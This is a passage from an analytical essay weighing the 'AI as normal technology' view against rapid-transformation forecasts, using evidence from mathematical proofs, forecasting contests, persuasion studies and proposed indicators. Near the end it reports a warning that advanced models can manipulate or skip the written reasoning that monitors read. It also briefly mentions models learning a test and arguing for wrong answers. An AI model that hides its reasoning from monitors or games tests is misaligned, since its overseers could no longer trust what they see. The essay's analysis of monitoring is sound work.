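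A proof of P ≠ NP would probably be weak evidence about the two views as well. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December that the question was still open. Some experts think AI can't settle it alone. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) argues that a proof needs new techniques that AI won't come up with by itself, though its author admits to not foreseeing that AI would find proofs at all. If AI does find one by itself, those experts will have been wrong about mathematics. But after 2026 both camps should already expect AI to solve more famous problems, so we would learn little about hospitals or economic growth from one more.

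### From proofs to open-ended work

A more important question is whether AI's success in mathematics will carry over to work that no computer can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at any task with a clear test of success, including AI research. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. *Understanding AI* instead raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

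Checking helps because it lets an AI fail many times and keep only the attempts that work. Suppose only one in a thousand of a system's attempts at a proof succeeds. If it makes 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, and a proof checker will identify the success. This approach doesn't work for a wedding, because the couple can't hold it thousands of times and choose the best one.

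The Riemann proof shows how uneven the result can be. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. When he asked Claude to write the argument in words, it produced more than 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty". The system could prove the theorem but couldn't explain it, and only the proof could be checked automatically. Similarly, mathematicians told NPR that they believed OpenAI's 166 pages on Navier–Stokes were correct but had learned little from them.

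The length of a task matters less than whether something corrects the AI along the way. NDTV reports that Claude spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, largely autonomously. Few office projects need as many steps. But Claude could check each step immediately, whereas someone planning a company's strategy may wait years to learn whether it was right, and may never be sure.

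AI research is only partly like mathematics. A company can test whether a new training method raises a model's scores, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But each full test can require an expensive training run, so nobody can try 10,000 methods at full scale. Researchers also have to judge whether a higher score means the model has become more useful or has only learned the test.

Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They gave AI agents whole research questions, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in October, when two models fell far short of a training method that people had recently invented. These are the right kind of tests, but there have been few, and each covers particular models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs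 regularly, which will be much more informative because it will show whether the gap lasts for years or closes within months.

In a third possible outcome, AI becomes superhuman at tasks where a computer can check its answers and remains mediocre at others. The rapid-transformation view would then be wrong about jobs and government, but Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control might also be misplaced, because breaking into computers is one of those tasks.

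### Forecasting

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could clearly be proved wrong. They think there are few real-world tasks in which, as in chess, human limitations are severe enough for AI to far surpass people. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. So they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

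Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where a negative number means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
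| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. But when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, the professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten bots, so the near-tie applies to the best systems, not to AI forecasting in general.

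Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot was leading in late August. A year before, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he works with a company that makes forecasting bots. AFP later reported that AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI system had won.

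In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *The copier line* points out a weakness in the test's prediction-market questions, where forecasters can see the market's price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a system could look expert by copying the market.

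So far the prediction holds, because AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly overtaken them. This isn't strong evidence for the normal-technology view, since bots that will overtake the professionals would also have to match them first. The next few seasons will be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies that the bots' scores should level off near zero, because chance limits both sides. If the best bots instead lead by 10 points, about half the professionals' lead in 2025, for several seasons, then people weren't near the limit.

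Narayanan and Kapoor left their claim partly open to interpretation. They said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that turn out too high or too low on average. They also compared AI with people who have "simple automated tools". That comparison becomes meaningless if the tools can include another forecasting AI, because a professional who copies a bot's forecast will always match the bot.

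Governments also need forecasts of how a policy would change an outcome, which are harder to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts thought it had since improved but still trailed the best human forecasters. Unlike ordinary forecasts, these may also be impossible to check against events, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy a government rejected.

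### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because a fair experiment would involve trying to persuade people to do something that harms them. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", in which language models tried to change what people believed or to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. Participants lost nothing by changing a belief, and people often give to charity without any pressure, so neither result shows that AI could persuade someone to hand over a password or sabotage an employer.

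"Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders", a 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, came closer. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while either a language model or a paid human tried to influence them. The model was more persuasive than the humans, even when it argued for wrong answers that reduced people's earnings. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the sums were small and the participants made mistakes while trying to earn money rather than knowingly giving up something they valued.

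The prediction should not count as right merely because nobody has run the dangerous version of the experiment. Fraud could provide better evidence. If criminals used AI and human callers on similar victims, police records might show which took more money. The records could miss the most persuasive callers, though, because their victims may never realise they were defrauded.

### Six indicators

The table below lists six things researchers could track. Neither camp has agreed to the thresholds in the last column, and reasonable people might choose others.

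| Indicator | If AI is normal technology | If transformation is rapid | Late 2026 | What should change minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided open-ended research | It lags far behind checkable work for many years | AI matches the best researchers within a few years | Reviewers rejected the agents' papers | Blind reviewers accept AI's papers as often as people's, or still reject nearly all of them in 2029 |
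| Speed-up of AI research | It levels off | It grows with each new model | Perhaps 1.7 times at Anthropic | An outside estimate above 4, or one still below 2 in 2029 |
| Reliability on long, messy tasks | It improves slowly, one industry at a time | It improves quickly once AI does AI research | People helped with over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Agents finish 99% of week-long projects alone, or need as much help in 2029 as now |
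| Time from capability to wide use | Decades in most high-stakes work | A few years, as AI helps to remove obstacles | Little over a year for coding agents, over two decades for driverless cars | Hospitals reorganise around AI within three years of its proving reliable, or have barely begun after ten |
| Economic growth | Gradual gains, as with computers | Growth far above anything in the past | US output per hour up 2.1% in a year | Growth in output per hour above 5% for two years, or ordinary growth five years after AI can do most office work |
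| Autonomous systems in critical roles | Rare, narrow and easy to overrule | Common, because those who hold back fall behind | Driverless taxis in cities but not on California's freeways | AI runs power grids or banks that people can't practically take back, or competitors still keep people in charge when AI is clearly better |

The top three indicators measure AI systems, and the bottom three measure what society does with them. We could best test whether society can hold back AI's effects when AI is extremely capable. Suppose AI becomes as good as the best researchers in 2028, and five years later the economy is growing at 2% and people still run the power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have been right about what they care about most, even though strong AGI, or something close to it, had arrived. If AI stalls instead, the rapid-transformation view will have failed, but we won't have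 learned whether society could have held back the effects of a much better system.

Some popular statistics don't belong in the table because they measure effort instead of results. Kahn reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. That doesn't mean the agents produced three times as much research as the people, since a company could double the agents' hours by giving them more pointless tasks. High-level planning also made up only a tiny share of the work researchers handed over.

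OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 provides a better test. The system would choose its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If outside experts agree that OpenAI has succeeded, that will be strong evidence for the rapid-transformation view. If OpenAI declares success by its own measures, as it did in September for an "automated research intern", the evidence will be much weaker, because a company that wants to meet its target has reason to choose generous measures.

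### Signals that might come too late

Economic growth is one of the most convincing indicators but also one of the slowest. Suppose AI takes over AI research in January 2028, firms need a year to put the results to use, and economists want two years of data to rule out a passing boom. They would then reach a conclusion in 2031. If each generation of AI took three months to develop, the systems of 2031 would be about 12 generations newer than those that started the boom. A government that waited for the growth figures could learn that the transformation was rapid only after most of it had happened.

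The use of AI in critical roles is good evidence that people have given up control, but this evidence too may come when control is already hard to get back. For example, a bank that has dismissed the staff who understood its systems can't quickly rehire them.

Evidence from the speed-up of AI research and from open-ended trials would come much earlier. But outsiders can measure the speed-up only if companies give them access, as Anthropic did with METR, and a company far ahead might have reason to refuse. Trials of public models could miss a breakthrough in a model that a company kept for its own research.

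Some early signals may also become harder to read as AI improves. Companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that this method is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they write down, and can finish some complicated tasks without writing any. Finding no worrying reasoning in 2028 might therefore be less reassuring than it would have been in 2025.

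Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more. If companies slow down because they can't tell whether their systems are safe, that would be a bottleneck of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though it would arise inside the laboratories they pay least attention to.

### How each side could explain away a bad result

Supporters of the normal-technology view could explain away almost any AI success. When AI masters a task, they could say the task was checkable and therefore never open-ended. If bots beat professional forecasters, supporters could give the professionals better tools. Their prediction that change will take decades will also be hard to refute for a long time, because they could count slow growth in 2030 as confirmation and dismiss faster growth as a boom. Narayanan and Kapoor have been more candid, naming recursive self-improvement as a development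 that would make them more likely to be wrong.

People who expect rapid transformation could explain a missed forecast by postponing the date, claiming that companies are hiding the decisive systems, or blaming regulation for holding back an economy that would otherwise have grown rapidly. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown. That assumption is reasonable, but defenders of the forecast could use it as an excuse if companies adopt a waiting period like Amodei's.

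Both sides could prevent much of this by deciding beforehand what evidence would count. For example, a forecaster might expect a milestone in 12 months when each generation of AI takes six. A compulsory 90-day wait would stretch each generation to nine months, so the same progress should take about 18. The forecaster could announce that figure when the rule came in, and accept that the forecast had failed if the milestone took longer. Someone who expects slow change could name a profession, say how reliable AI would have to become at its work, and say how soon wide adoption would have to come to prove them wrong.

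The two camps have started on something like this. In their joint essay, they said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish in advance between the two futures they predict. Such measurements would be more useful than either side's own scorecard, because people rarely accept a test that their opponents chose after seeing the result.
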